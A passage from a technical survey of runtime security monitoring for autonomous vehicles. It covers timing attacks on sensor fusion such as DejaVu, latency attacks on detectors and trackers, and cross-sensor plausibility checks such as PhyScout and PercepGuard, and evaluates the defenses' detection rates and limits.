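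The same order makes sense inside a vehicle, where rules can check identities, statistical limits can check timing, and a learned model can look for contradictions among the values. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from Virginia Tech, divides the work on CAN traffic similarly. It presents both a lightweight detector based on statistical features and a neural network that detects stealthy changes to the signals.

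### When normal behavior changes

A software update may rename a topic, split one program into two or double a publishing rate, and the old baseline would flag each change as an intrusion. The operator should therefore tie every baseline to an exact software version, generate a new list of publishers from the new code, and record new timings before release. Logging the new baseline's alarms for a while without acting on them would expose limits that are too tight. Checking file hashes can confirm that the new programs are the ones the developer released.

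Driving conditions also change the flow of messages. An open road returns fewer laser points than a street lined with buildings, and a busy junction produces longer object lists. Dense traffic slows processing, so messages arrive later. One set of limits wide enough for all these conditions would let an attacker change messages considerably without being detected. Limits that depend on the conditions can be tighter, but they need much more recorded driving, and rare conditions will still cause false alarms.

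Sensors also age, so Pesé and colleagues suggest that carmakers collect normal data from the whole fleet and periodically send out revised thresholds. Making sure that the data are normal is difficult. In *Securing Swarms*, a detector trained only on normal ROSPaCe data reached 86.7% accuracy. When attacks were mixed into the training data, the same method's accuracy fell to 20.9%, and it detected only 6% of attacks. A baseline that updates itself on the road carries a similar risk, because an attacker could shift it a little at a time. It is safer to approve updates outside the vehicle and keep the original limits for comparison.

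Even when a vehicle is working normally, its sensors do not all measure at exactly the same time. A spinning LiDAR that completes ten turns a second measures objects in different directions up to 100 ms apart, while a camera captures its image much faster. *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset of recorded driving, compares ways of matching LiDAR and camera data. Pairing whole messages by timestamp gave an average overlap of 0.37 between matched objects, where 1 is perfect. Matching each object to the image taken closest to when the object was measured raised this to 0.46. A monitor that looks for mismatches between sensors has to allow for this ordinary error.

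### DejaVu: matching timestamps, different moments

Shahriar and colleagues' timing attack, DejaVu, exploits the step just before sensor fusion, in which the software pairs images and scans by their timestamps. ROS 2's usual tool for this accepts a pair only if the timestamps differ by no more than a set tolerance, which was 0.10 seconds in the tests.

Let *t* be a message's timestamp and *u* the moment when the sensor captured the data. The software checks that

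|*t*(camera) − *t*(LiDAR)| ≤ 0.10 s

but fusion only works properly if |*u*(camera) − *u*(LiDAR)| is small. On a healthy vehicle, *t* and *u* are almost equal, so the check is enough. DejaVu separates them. Suppose a camera captures an image at 10.00 seconds and a LiDAR scan dates from 9.90 seconds but carries the timestamp 10.00. The reported difference is zero and the real one is 100 ms. At a closing speed of 10 metres per second, a car in the scan is 1 metre from its position in the image (0.1 s × 10 m/s). Both messages are genuine, and nothing in either one looks wrong.

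The researchers describe three forms of the attack. The traces in this table are inferences from how each form works:

| What the attacker controls | What changes | Trace in the message flow | Check likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sensor's computer | The timestamps of genuine data | A jump when the attack begins, then perhaps nothing | Rate, jitter and value range |
| The network's shared clock | The time that every sensor uses | Pauses and jumps in the timestamps | A comparison of timestamps with that clock |
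| A program posing as a sensor | Old data with new timestamps, sent alongside the real data | A second publisher and a higher message rate | Value range and the tolerance between timestamps |

Shahriar and colleagues tested how delayed sensor data affects MVXNet, a detector that fuses camera and LiDAR data, using the public KITTI dataset. They measured detection with mean average precision (mAP), a score that falls when a detector misses objects, reports ones that aren't there or misplaces them. Delaying the LiDAR by one frame, about 100 ms, cut the score from 84.1 to 9.7 for cars and from 87.6 to 34.2 for pedestrians. Delaying the camera made almost no difference, because this detector relies mainly on the LiDAR.

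Part of the 88.5% loss comes from how detections are scored. KITTI's usual rule counts a detected car as correct only if its box overlaps the real one by at least 70%. If a 4-metre car appears 1 metre too far forward, the two boxes share 3 metres of a combined length of 5, so the overlap is 60% and the detection counts as an error. The planner would still receive a car, but in the wrong place. The result therefore shows that small delays cause position errors that matter, but not that the vehicle fails to detect nearly nine cars in ten.

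Delays also made a newer detector, BEVFusion, less accurate. On nuScenes, its score for cars fell from 88.8 to 30.5 when the LiDAR was one frame late, and to 9.6 when both sensors were one frame late. nuScenes has labels only twice a second, so a one-frame delay in this test may be longer than 100 ms.

Tracking depended more on the camera. A three-frame camera delay reduced a tracker's accuracy on KITTI by 73%, on a measure that counts missed objects, false objects and confused identities. When both sensors had the same constant delay of five frames, accuracy fell by only 1.4%, because the images and scans still matched. Random delays of up to five frames on both sensors reduced accuracy by 60.5%.

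Shahriar and colleagues also built a small vehicle network from four Raspberry Pi computers and automotive Ethernet equipment. Two of the computers replayed KITTI's camera and LiDAR data, a third paired the messages, and the fourth interfered with the shared clock. Before the attack, the true time difference within each pair stayed under the 0.10-second tolerance. During the attack it repeatedly exceeded the tolerance, but the software accepted the pairs anyway. This version of the attack is not especially stealthy, because the sensors stopped publishing briefly each time the clock jumped back. A tight limit on the gap between messages would probably catch it.

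The tests on Autoware used a simulated district of Tokyo. A malicious program posed as the vehicle's three LiDARs and published old scans with new timestamps. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at a junction. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old scans also disturbed localization, and the vehicle hit a kerb. This attack leaves the most obvious trace of the three attacks, since the real LiDAR programs may still be publishing on the same topics. A monitor with a list of permitted publishers could raise an alarm before any fusion. The same collisions would be much harder to prevent if the attacker controlled the real LiDAR computer.

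Nobody has tried DejaVu on a physical vehicle. The attacker needs access to the internal network and detailed knowledge of the system, and irregular delays on a real network would make the timing harder to control.

### Comparing the contents

Signed timestamps, message counters and several independent clocks would make timing attacks harder. If an attacker still falsifies the time, the monitor has to determine from the data whether an image and a scan show the same moment. Shahriar and colleagues argue that earlier checks such as PhyScout and PercepGuard, which look for contradictions in the perceived objects, would miss small shifts in time.

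The first detector converts each image and each scan into a list of numbers, using a network trained to give similar lists to data from the same moment. It compares each of the last three images with each of the last three scans, producing a three-by-three table of similarities. A second model, which needs no examples of attacks, learns what these tables look like in normal driving and flags unusual ones.

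The detector's area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attacked sample a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Under a constant delay, the AUC was 0.968 on KITTI and 0.985 on nuScenes. Under random delays, it fell to 0.918 and 0.881, because random shifts sometimes leave an image and a scan close together in time, and other shifts can resemble ordinary jitter.

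*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Barat and colleagues, 2026) tests Aion, the same team's second defense, on seven delay patterns. One of Aion's two changes is that its training accounts for the similarity of neighboring frames. The penalty for treating an image and a scan as similar is weighted by tanh(*d*/τ), where *d* is the number of frames between them and τ sets the sensitivity. With τ = 3, the weight is 0.32 for data one frame apart and 0.93 for data five frames apart, so near misses are penalized less than gross errors.

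Aion also looks for the best route through the table of similarities, a method called dynamic time warping. This simplified example uses three consecutive readings and a LiDAR that is one frame late. Data from the same moment score 1 and all other combinations score 0:

| | Scan from moment 0 | Scan from moment 1 | Scan from moment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from moment 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Image from moment 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
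| Image from moment 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A route runs from the top left to the bottom right and can move right, down or diagonally. With synchronized sensors, the ones would lie on the diagonal and the best route would total 3. Here the best route leaves the diagonal to pass through two ones, so it totals 2. The lower total produces a higher anomaly score.

When only one sensor was under attack, Aion's AUC was between 0.92 and 0.98 for all seven attack patterns, including gradual drift. Aion added 3.26 ms of computing time per frame on an older graphics card. A simpler detector that measured only irregular gaps between timestamps did much worse, with an AUC often below 0.8 on KITTI and 0.7 on nuScenes. This supports comparing contents. However, the two teams' attacks differ in design, so Aion's figures cannot be compared directly with those of the first detector.

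Aion failed when both sensors froze together. Its AUC was 0.13 on KITTI and 0.10 on nuScenes, far below chance, so it usually rated the attacked data as more normal than real driving. A frozen image and a frozen scan from the same moment match perfectly. Reversing the order of frames in both sensors brought the AUC to about 0.5. Shahriar and colleagues report an average of 0.92 for "most" attacks on both sensors, but this leaves out freezing and reversal, which lower the average to 0.75.

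Aion also detects less at a realistic alarm threshold. With false alarms below 1%, it flagged between 3% and 71% of the attacked windows when one sensor was affected, depending on the pattern and dataset. A longer attack produces many windows, which gives the monitor several chances to detect it. But even a 1% false-alarm rate means 360 false alarms an hour at 10 Hz, so a single flagged window should not make the vehicle brake.

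Aion can also miss an attack when the vehicle is stationary in a still scene, because every image and scan looks like the one before. But if both sensors freeze while the vehicle is moving, data from the inertial sensor and the wheels can reveal the attack, as they can when a scene is replayed. Shahriar and colleagues propose adding these sources to Aion.

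## Monitoring processing time and computing load

A check on message flow can show that an object list arrived 300 ms late, but not why. The camera may have recorded an unusually crowded street, another program may have taken over the processor, or an attacker may have designed the image to be slow to process. To tell these causes apart, a monitor has to measure how long each component works, how much computing power it uses, and how long data wait between components.

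### What to measure

| Measurement | What a rise could mean | An innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Run time of one component | An input designed to be slow | A crowded scene |
| End-to-end delay, from sensor reading to command | Slowing anywhere along the path | Unlucky timing between two timers |
| Missed deadlines | A delay large enough to matter | A short burst of other work |
| Queue length | Work arriving faster than a component can finish it | Several sensors delivering at once |
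| Processor and graphics-chip use | An extra program, or extra work in a known one | Dense traffic, or a chip that has slowed down to cool off |
| Memory | A stored list that keeps growing | Normal filling after start-up |
| Power | More calculation for each input | Cooling fans in hot weather |

The slack of a task is *d* − *f*, where *d* is its deadline and *f* is the time it finishes. A perception cycle with a 100 ms deadline that takes 70 ms has 30 ms of slack. If it takes 110 ms, its slack is −10 ms and it has missed the deadline. Slack is more useful to a monitor than a count of misses, because it can shrink well before the first miss. The survey *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also lists the longest run of consecutive misses and the time the system takes to recover.

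Deadlines should differ by component. In the Autoware setup that Yano and Azumi describe, localization has a 20 ms deadline and object tracking runs on a 100 ms timer, so a 30 ms delay could be a failure in localization but harmless in tracking. Whole paths through several components also need time limits, because waiting between timers adds delay.

The most informative measurement depends on the hardware. *Can't Slow me Down* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) profiled an object detector flooded with false candidates. On small embedded boards, the extra time came mainly from calculation in the graphics chip. On desktop graphics cards, it came mainly from moving data between the card and the main processor, so a monitor that tracked only calculation could underestimate the slowdown. Power is probably a weak signal for cameras, since the survey cites a study in which inputs designed to waste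 energy raised an image classifier's consumption by at most about 3%.

### Attaching a delay to its source

Tracing tools record when each piece of work starts and ends. One such tool, ros2_tracing, combines operating system records with probes, which are small logging points inside ROS 2. Shih and colleagues explain that the probes time each callback, the function that a node runs when a message arrives or a timer fires. Later extensions link the message a callback received to the message it then published, so an engineer can trace one camera image through the whole chain of callbacks.

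CARET and a similar tool, Autoware_Perf, measure the delay along such paths. TILDE also tracks the age of the data behind each message and detects missed deadlines while the system runs. The links are sometimes hard to recover, because a ROS 2 program can publish at any point during a callback, and some data wait in a queue inside a node without triggering anything.

A trace of two camera images might look like this, with invented numbers:

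| Step | Normal image | Slow image |
|---|---|---|
| Image waits for the detector | 3 ms | 3 ms |
| Detector runs | 35 ms | 37 ms |
| Detections wait for the tracker | 1 ms | 1 ms |
| Tracker runs | 4 ms | 302 ms |
| Total | 43 ms | 343 ms |

Almost all of the extra 300 ms is time the tracker spent running, so the monitor should examine the tracker's input. If the tracker had instead waited 299 ms and then run for 4 ms, a more likely cause would be another program occupying the processor.

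At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), the vehicle travels 4.5 metres during the extra 300 ms. Suppose it would normally start braking 25 metres from a stopped car and decelerate at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 22.5 metres to stop, so it would stop 2.5 metres from the car. With the delay, only 20.5 metres remain when braking starts, and the vehicle hits the car at about 4.5 metres per second (16 km/h).

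Ideally, the monitor would detect that a task is about to miss its deadline before it does. Researchers have proposed doing this by comparing the task's progress with intermediate time limits. Yano and Azumi still list early detection as an open problem for production vehicles, because a warning that comes too late leaves no time for a safe response, and one that comes too early triggers the response needlessly.

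### Attacks that slow perception down

A latency attack uses an input that takes unusually long to process. The output may or may not be wrong. The input can have a normal size and arrive at the normal rate, so checks on message flow would find nothing unusual until the result is late.

Many object detectors are vulnerable to being slowed down because they first propose many candidate boxes, often several for the same object. A filter called non-maximum suppression then compares the boxes and removes duplicates. Wang and colleagues model the filter's run time as constant up to a certain number of candidates and, beyond that, proportional to the square of the number of candidates, so doubling the candidates can quadruple the time. Overload, an attack from 2023, raises the detector's confidence in false candidates so that more of them reach the filter. In reported tests, processing a single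 image took up to ten times longer. SlowLiDAR, from the same year, slowed six LiDAR detection systems with altered point clouds.

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) moved the attack to the tracker. The attack creates false objects and makes them reappear before the tracker deletes them, so they accumulate. If the detector passes on at most *D* objects per frame and the tracker keeps lost objects for *R* frames, the tracker can hold about *R* × *D* objects, which it must compare with up to *D* new detections. Limiting the detections per frame therefore does not stop the attack.

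On one graphics card, SlowTrack raised the total perception time of a simple tracking system from about 21 to 1,082 ms, while Overload raised it to 411 ms. Ma and colleagues added delays of this kind to Apollo in a simulator. The vehicle crashed in 76 of 80 runs with SlowTrack's delays, in 33 of 80 with Overload's, and never without an attack. These runs are good evidence that the delays are dangerous, but the simulated vehicle did not process any attacked images. *SlowPerception* (2024) filmed attacks in the physical world, using a projector according to a survey by Gu and colleagues. The average delay was 2.5 seconds, with 1,918 objects in the tracker.

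The survey also describes EVADE, a 2025 evaluation that casts doubt on attacks against the detector alone. EVADE tested four of these attacks, including Overload, on 15 versions of the YOLO detector. The attacks did not transfer between versions or sizes, so an attacker would need to know the exact model. EVADE also concluded that attackers could not produce enough candidates to push the filter past 100 to 500 ms when it runs on a graphics chip. It based this conclusion on timings of artificial candidates and each model's limits, and did not time every attack on every device. EVADE does not cover the accumulation of objects in a tracker, so SlowTrack is the more serious concern for a monitor.

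Newer detectors that have no duplicate filter still leave the system open to that problem. *TrackFlood* (2026) attacks the tracker that processes the output of such detectors. According to the survey, the detector's run time stayed within 1% of normal. With small image changes, the total delay rose by 9% to 47% in one tracker, and no frame missed the 33 ms deadline. With changes four times as large, the delay in another tracker reached 13.5 times normal, and every frame was late. A monitor that timed only the detector would not have detected either slowdown.

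### Limiting the work

One defense is to train the detector to produce fewer false candidates. Wang and colleagues' Underload trains it on attacked images, altered mostly in the background, where false objects are easiest to create. Training continues until the hardware can process the candidates in time. On a Jetson Orin NX, a small computer for robots, Underload raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images per second.

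Defending a detector against these attacks can make it much less accurate in normal use. On a dataset of ordinary photographs, one detector's score without an attack fell from 73.3 to 68.9. On a driving dataset, it fell from 50.7 to 34.6, although the score under the Overload attack rose from 4.7 to 26.5. Losing about a third of the detector's normal score to resist a rare attack would be hard to justify on a vehicle.

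Another defense is to limit the work a component accepts, but this helps only if the limit applies before the step that takes the most computation. For example, YOLO detectors often return at most 300 objects, but they apply this limit after the duplicate filter has finished. The limit therefore protects the tracker from a sudden surge in objects but doesn't protect the filter.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *TrackShield*, put limits inside the tracker. (Zonghua Gu is the first author of both this paper and the survey.) Before each matching step, TrackShield admits only a fixed number of existing objects and new detections, based on the 99th percentile in normal video. When its monitor finds signs of an attack, it also restricts new objects and deletes recent or weakly matched ones. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the results for one video were:

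| | Normal, no defense | Attack, no defense | Attack, TrackShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in the tracker | 20.5 | 1,677.7 | 1.8 |
| Average tracking time | 3.27 ms | 139.90 ms | 6.27 ms |
| Perception time, slowest 1% of frames | 41.4 ms or more | 190.9 ms or more | 48.8 ms or more |
| Frames over 50 ms | 0% | 100% | 0.7% |

TrackShield added about 1 ms per frame and slightly reduced normal tracking accuracy, from 57.6 to 56.5. But in a separate accuracy test under attack, the defended tracker missed 12,047 of 12,075 real objects across 400 frames. The undefended tracker missed 8,263 and reported nearly 190,000 false ones, so neither output was safe to drive on. TrackShield's benefit is that the rest of the software keeps running and can switch to a fallback, a simpler or separate function that takes over. This switch is necessary because a planner that relied on the nearly empty object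 list would keep driving.

The limit does not protect work done outside it. In a test with a different tracker, TrackShield reduced the average tracking time from 26.65 to 10.94 seconds. The tracker spent nearly all of the remaining time comparing the objects' appearance, which it does before the limit applies.

### A baseline for crowded scenes

Like the limits on message flow, the limits on load should depend on the scene. Yano and Azumi recommend explicitly modeling the part of the run time that depends on the scene and treating only the rest as random. Suppose recordings show that a tracker takes 2 ms plus 0.1 ms for each object. At a junction with 60 objects, the expected time is 8 ms. A measured time of 9 ms is 1 ms over, which may be ordinary variation, but a time of 40 ms is 32 ms over and needs an explanation.

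This baseline cannot detect an attack that slows the tracker by adding false objects, because it counts those objects when predicting the run time. If an attacker adds 1,700 false objects to an empty road, the baseline predicts 172 ms, the tracker takes 172 ms, and the residual is zero. The monitor therefore needs two checks. The first compares the run time with the number of objects, which can reveal an overheated chip or a hidden program. The second compares the number of objects with the number expected in the scene, using data the attacker has not altered, such as radar detections or past traffic at that place.

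TrackShield's monitor uses six measures of the tracker's workload instead of processing time, because a time limit would need new settings for each device and would raise alarms when the chip overheats. The measures are the number of objects, the growth in that number, the demand for new objects, the number of possible matches, the share of existing objects that are matched, and the share of new detections that are matched. The last two help distinguish a crowd from an attack, because real people and cars can usually be matched from frame to frame. In the tests, the median share of detections that were matched was 0.55 in normal video and 0.25 under attack.

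The monitor scores each measure by

*z* = (*x* − μ) / *s*

where *x* is the current value, μ is a running average and *s* is the typical variation. Each accepted frame moves the average 2% of the way towards the new value. For counts, *s* is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation (the typical distance from the middle value) plus 5% of the middle value, with a minimum of 1. In this invented example, 18 objects appear in each scene:

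| Scene | Usual number | Median absolute deviation | *s* | New number | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 12 | 1 | 2.1 | 30 | 8.6 |
| Busy junction | 40 | 4 | 7.9 | 58 | 2.3 |

The monitor flags a frame when the weighted sum of the scores exceeds 6, so the increase on the quiet street would be enough by itself. Three flagged frames out of the last five count as a sustained anomaly. For the match shares, the score increases when the share falls rather than when it rises.

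At this threshold, TrackShield responded on 5.2% of normal frames in the accuracy test. That rate is acceptable if the response is a mild limit on new objects, but far too high if the response is an alarm that makes the vehicle stop. With a threshold of 4, it responded on almost every normal frame, and the tracking score fell from 57.6 to 17.4. Driving from an empty road into a busy junction might also cause repeated false alarms, because flagged frames do not update the average. Separate baselines for different kinds of road would help.

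The test videos come from MOT17, a pedestrian-tracking dataset, and the attack could alter the images by any amount. In the video with the most objects, the attack barely worked, raising the average from 41.5 to 50.2. Nobody has yet tested TrackShield against an attacker who knows how it works and might increase the load gradually so that the average rises with it. The fixed limits would still apply, but only to the matching work.

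### Checking the order of program steps

An intruder who runs new code on the vehicle's computer may use too little processing power to be noticed. Control-flow monitoring instead looks for program steps that run in the wrong order. Before release, engineers map the blocks of code in a program and the permitted jumps between them. At run time, the monitor compares the actual sequence with this map. A jump to unknown code, a skipped security check or a loop that repeats too often counts as an anomaly.

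The monitor often depends on the software's own records, which an intruder may be able to falsify. *Towards Model-based Run-time Cybersecurity* (Sachenbacher, Leucker and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the example of a login service for industrial equipment. The service should check a password and then a second proof of identity before it opens a session. An attacker enters through a maintenance path, jumps to injected code, rewrites the activity records and opens a session without the second check. The false records show a refused maintenance request and a session with missing details. The monitor detects an anomaly but attributes it to a configuration or logging problem.

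The proposed defence is a physically separate hardware observer. Many processors have a trace unit that outputs a compressed record of the jumps they make. A separate device, which the main processor cannot read or change, reconstructs the sequence and compares it with the map. In the login example, it would find the forbidden jump and the missing check. The disagreement between the hardware and software records would be evidence of an attack. The device could also hold back the processor's output briefly until it has checked the steps that produced it. On a vehicle, that would delay every brake command, so the delay would have to fit within the control deadline.

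Nobody has tested the complete proposal. As of August 2026, Sachenbacher and colleagues had built parts of the design but had not fully integrated them, and they do not report detection rates, false alarm rates or delays. The login attack is an example worked through on paper and does not involve a vehicle. The separation is sensible because an intruder would have to deceive two systems consistently, but there is no evidence yet of how well it would work on driving software.

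The trace unit can lose data when its buffer overflows, and code that loads while the program is running is hard to match to the map. Continuous hardware checking would also take too much computing power and bandwidth, so Sachenbacher and colleagues want to use software monitoring to trigger it. This brings back part of the original weakness, because an intruder who makes the software records look entirely normal might never trigger the hardware check. Also running a few hardware checks at random times would reduce that risk.

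Some attacks also follow only permitted steps. A false image can make a detector run exactly the same code as a real image would, and a latency attack may change only how many times a loop repeats.

### Attacks at normal cost

Load monitoring cannot detect an attack that changes an output without changing the work needed to produce it. Calculating a braking value of 1.25 metres per second squared takes no longer than calculating 1.43, and moving a car three metres sideways in the object list does not change the number of objects.

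Altered outputs can reach the vehicle's controls. For *BRAUM* (2022), Gan, Whatmough and colleagues injected 14,196 errors into an older version of Autoware, including altered outputs that imitated attacks. Errors in the program that makes driving decisions always reached the steering, throttle or brake commands, as did about 81% of errors in a program near the end of the processing chain. Gan and colleagues did not measure computing load, but replacing one number with another should barely affect it.

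If the attacker needs an extra program to alter the value, that program may still show up in processor or memory use, but a laser or a pattern on the road leaves no such trace on the vehicle's computer. Hiding an object slightly reduces the computing load. In the invented baseline, removing the stopped car would shorten the tracker's processing time by 0.1 ms, far less than its normal variation.

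## Comparing sensors and perceived objects

A monitor can detect that an attacker has moved a stopped car sideways in the object list only by comparing the list with another source of information about the same car. The other sensors are the obvious source. The monitor can also use the car's history, because a real car blocks laser pulses, moves only as a car can, and does not vanish or jump.

### Matching detections between sensors

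To compare a LiDAR with a camera, the monitor calculates where the corners of a LiDAR object would fall in the camera image, then looks for a camera detection that overlaps them. With a radar, it compares distance, direction and closing speed. It should use each sensor's detections from before fusion, since the fused list gives one position for each object and usually doesn't show whether the sensors disagreed. Some systems don't produce separate detections for each sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) describes early fusion, in which the software attaches image features to each LiDAR point before the object detector runs. A monitor for this kind of system would need its own simple detector for each sensor.

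A difference between two sensors means little until the monitor compares it with their ordinary errors. One common measure is

*r* = |*a* − *b*| / √(σ*a*² + σ*b*²)

where *a* and *b* are the two readings and σ*a* and σ*b* are their typical errors. Values around 1 are ordinary, and values above 4 are rare. In this invented example, the car is 40 metres away and an attack makes the LiDAR place it at 45 metres. The typical distance errors are 0.1 metres for the LiDAR, 0.5 for the radar and 4 for the camera.

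| Comparison | Normal readings | *r* | Readings under attack | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and radar | 40.0 and 40.4 m | 0.8 | 45.0 and 40.4 m | 9.0 |
| LiDAR and camera | 40.0 and 44.0 m | 1.0 | 45.0 and 44.0 m | 0.2 |

The radar exposes the attack, while the camera's estimate happens to be closer to the false distance than to the true one. The camera is better at detecting a sideways shift. Moving a car 3 metres sideways at a distance of 40 metres shifts it by 75 pixels in the image if the camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels (1,000 × 3 / 40), and a good detector's box is normally only a few pixels off. A radar with a typical direction error of 2 degrees is 1.4 metres off at that distance. Two sensors can therefore check each other only on a quantity that both measure well.

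### Ordinary disagreements

Sensors often disagree even when a vehicle is working normally. A LiDAR on the roof may detect a pedestrian's head above a parked car that hides the pedestrian from a lower camera. A car 150 metres away may return too few laser points for a detector to recognize it, although the radar still measures it. Rain weakens laser returns and leaves drops on the camera lens, but affects radar much less. The sensors also measure at slightly different moments.

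The monitor therefore has to estimate how surprising each disagreement is. *What Would Trojans Do?* (2023) proposed a probabilistic monitor for disagreement between sensors. To illustrate the basic idea with invented numbers, suppose the camera normally detects a car 30 metres away in clear weather in 98% of frames, and a car 150 metres away in rain in 60%. The radar reports a car that the camera misses in five frames in a row. If the misses were independent, the probability of all five would be 0.02⁵, or about 3 in a billion, for the near car, and 0.4⁵, or about 1%, for the distant one. Missing the distant car would happen regularly on a busy road, but missing the near one needs an explanation.

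Real misses are correlated across frames, because low sun that blinds a camera in one frame will probably blind it in the next. Multiplying the per-frame miss rates therefore makes a long run of misses look far rarer than it is, so a team should count such runs in recorded driving instead.

Looking at several objects together also helps distinguish an attack from rain or a dirty lens. Rain affects every distant object and dirt affects one part of the image, but an attack that hides a single car may leave the cars beside it visible. An attacker can still wait for rain, when the monitor has to tolerate the most disagreement.

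### Persistence, movement and shadows

A car 40 metres ahead with a closing speed of 10 metres per second should be 39 metres ahead a tenth of a second later. If the object list then places it at 36 metres, the residual is 3 metres, which implies a closing speed of 40 metres per second over that step. Where a car first appears also matters, because a real one enters the scene at the edge of the sensors' view, at the limit of their range or from behind something. A car that first appears 15 metres ahead in the middle of an open lane has no plausible origin.

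Detectors often miss an object for a frame or two, so this check has to allow short gaps. It would also accept a false object that first appears far away and then approaches at a believable speed, as the ghost vehicle did.

Another check relies on solid objects blocking laser pulses. Suppose a LiDAR sits 2 metres above a flat road and a car 1.5 metres high stands 20 metres ahead. The lowest pulse that clears the car's roof reaches the road 80 metres from the LiDAR (20 × 2 / (2 − 1.5)). The LiDAR should therefore record no road surface between the car and that point. If it records road there, pulses have passed through the supposed car.

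CARLO, a defense from 2020, checks for this contradiction. In its developers' tests, it cut the average success rate of a LiDAR spoofing attack from about 80% to 5.5%. The check needs some tolerance because hedges, wire fences and open trailers let pulses through. A missing patch of road does not prove that an object is there, since a very dark surface may return no pulses. The check would also miss an attacker who controls the LiDAR's own computer and removes the points behind the false car.

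### PhyScout: predicting the camera image

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *PhyScout*, started from the observation that a human driver notices at once when an obstacle appears from nowhere. Their monitor uses ordinary camera images to test the information that the driving system acts on, such as an object's box, distance and class. It works in four steps:

1. It finds distinctive points in the image, mostly corners and edges. A pixel qualifies if 12 consecutive pixels on a 16-pixel circle around it differ clearly from it in brightness.
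2. It follows these points from frame to frame. Nearby points shift more than distant ones as the vehicle moves, so PhyScout can calculate each point's 3D position.
3. It predicts where the 3D points should appear in the current image if the reported information is correct.
4. It matches the predictions with points in the actual image and calculates the average error.

The error for one point is *e* = *z* − *h*(*x*′, *y*′), where *z* is the point's observed place in the image, *x*′ is the vehicle's reported position, *y*′ is the reported surroundings, and *h* projects a 3D point into the image.

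Suppose the object list contains a false obstacle 20 metres ahead, and the only real thing inside its box is a piece of kerb 40 metres ahead and 2 metres to the right. With the same focal length of 1,000 pixels, the kerb should appear 50 pixels right of the image center. If PhyScout uses the obstacle's reported distance of 20 metres for the kerb, it predicts that the kerb will appear 100 pixels right of center. The 50-pixel error shows that nothing in the image lies at the reported distance.

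The other two object checks work the opposite way, since a small error is the suspicious result:

| False information | What PhyScout compares | Sign of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| An obstacle that does not exist | Points inside the obstacle's box, placed at the reported distance | The predictions miss the actual points |
| A real obstacle missing from the list | Points in the place where the obstacle should now be | The points still match, although the box has gone |
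| A car with the label "bird" | Points inside the box before and after the label changed | The points still match, although the class has changed |

The first check is spatial because it compares the reported scene with the current image. The other two are also temporal because they depend on a sudden change in what the detector reports. PhyScout also has two checks for a false vehicle position.

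Xu and colleagues tested their PhyScout monitor with Apollo 7.0 in the CARLA driving simulator. They simulated attacks by having a malicious program change the messages between components, not by shining lasers at simulated sensors. The program added an obstacle for 100 frames or removed one for 50. The results are therefore relevant to intruders inside the software, although Xu and colleagues designed PhyScout for attacks on sensors and excluded such intruders from its aims.

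PhyScout detected all the simulated attacks. However, Xu and colleagues had used trials of each attack in five scenes to set the alarm thresholds so that every attacked scene would raise an alarm. Complete detection in similar scenes is therefore not surprising, and they give no false-alarm rate for hours of ordinary traffic. They also drove a small robot at 1 metre per second towards printed stop signs in an indoor test. PhyScout detected the altered signs in all 10 trials and raised no alarms for normal signs. Ten trials are too few to establish a high detection rate, because a monitor that misses 10% of attacks would still have about a one-in-three chance of catching all 10.

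The speed results are more convincing. Detection took 55 to 75 milliseconds, and finding the image points accounted for at least 90% of that. Apollo needed 208 milliseconds to turn false perception data into a control command, so the warning could arrive in time to stop the command. PhyScout needed no graphics chip and used about 8% of a desktop computer's processor while the vehicle was moving, but a vehicle's own computer may well be slower.

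Xu and colleagues also tried to disturb the image points. In one recorded scene, they had to move more than 62% of the points to disrupt the calculation. They also placed small patches, optimized to increase the error, at random positions in a recorded image, but these barely changed it. A larger error could cause a false alarm or conceal a missing obstacle. An attacker who adds a false obstacle needs a smaller error, which these tests do not cover. PhyScout's main weakness is that it relies on one camera. It does not cover heavy fog or very dim light, and an attacker who can replace the camera images controls the evidence PhyScout uses to check everything else.

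### A pedestrian at 15 metres per second

PhyScout detects when an object's label changes, but a false label may be present from the first frame. A monitor can catch some of these false labels by checking whether the object moves like a member of the class it is labeled as.

Suppose the autonomous vehicle is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) behind another car, at a constant distance of 20 metres. A screen on the back of the car ahead shows a pattern that makes the detector label the car "pedestrian". The measured relative speed is zero, so the object is also moving at 15 metres per second over the ground. Even the fastest sprinters only briefly exceed 12 metres per second, so the label or the speed must be wrong.

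Two consecutive frames are too close together for this check to be reliable. If the measured position can be wrong by 0.3 metres in either direction, two readings a tenth of a second apart can make the speed wrong by 6 metres per second (0.6 / 0.1). A real pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second could then seem to move at 7.5. Over a full second, the same errors change the speed by at most 0.6 metres per second, so the pedestrian would appear to move at no more than 2.1 metres per second, and the mislabeled car at no less than 14.4. The drawback is that the vehicle travels 15 metres during that second.

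The contradiction can also occur without an attack. A detector may label a life-sized photograph on the back of a bus as a pedestrian, or detect a motorcycle's rider but miss the motorcycle. In these cases, the monitor should treat the label as unreliable but should not report an attack.

*That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) turned this idea into a monitor called PercepGuard. It replaces the fixed speed limit with a neural network that has learned how the boxes of different classes change over time. The network predicts an object's class from the centers, heights and widths of its boxes over time, without using the image inside them. If that class differs from the detector's label, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

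On BDD100K, a public collection of real driving videos, PercepGuard detected up to 99% of attacks when the attackers did not know about it, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%. If that rate applies to each tracked object, a vehicle that tracks 500 objects an hour would raise up to 25 false alarms an hour. When attackers knew about PercepGuard and altered the shape of the boxes as well as the label, detection fell to 85.6%.

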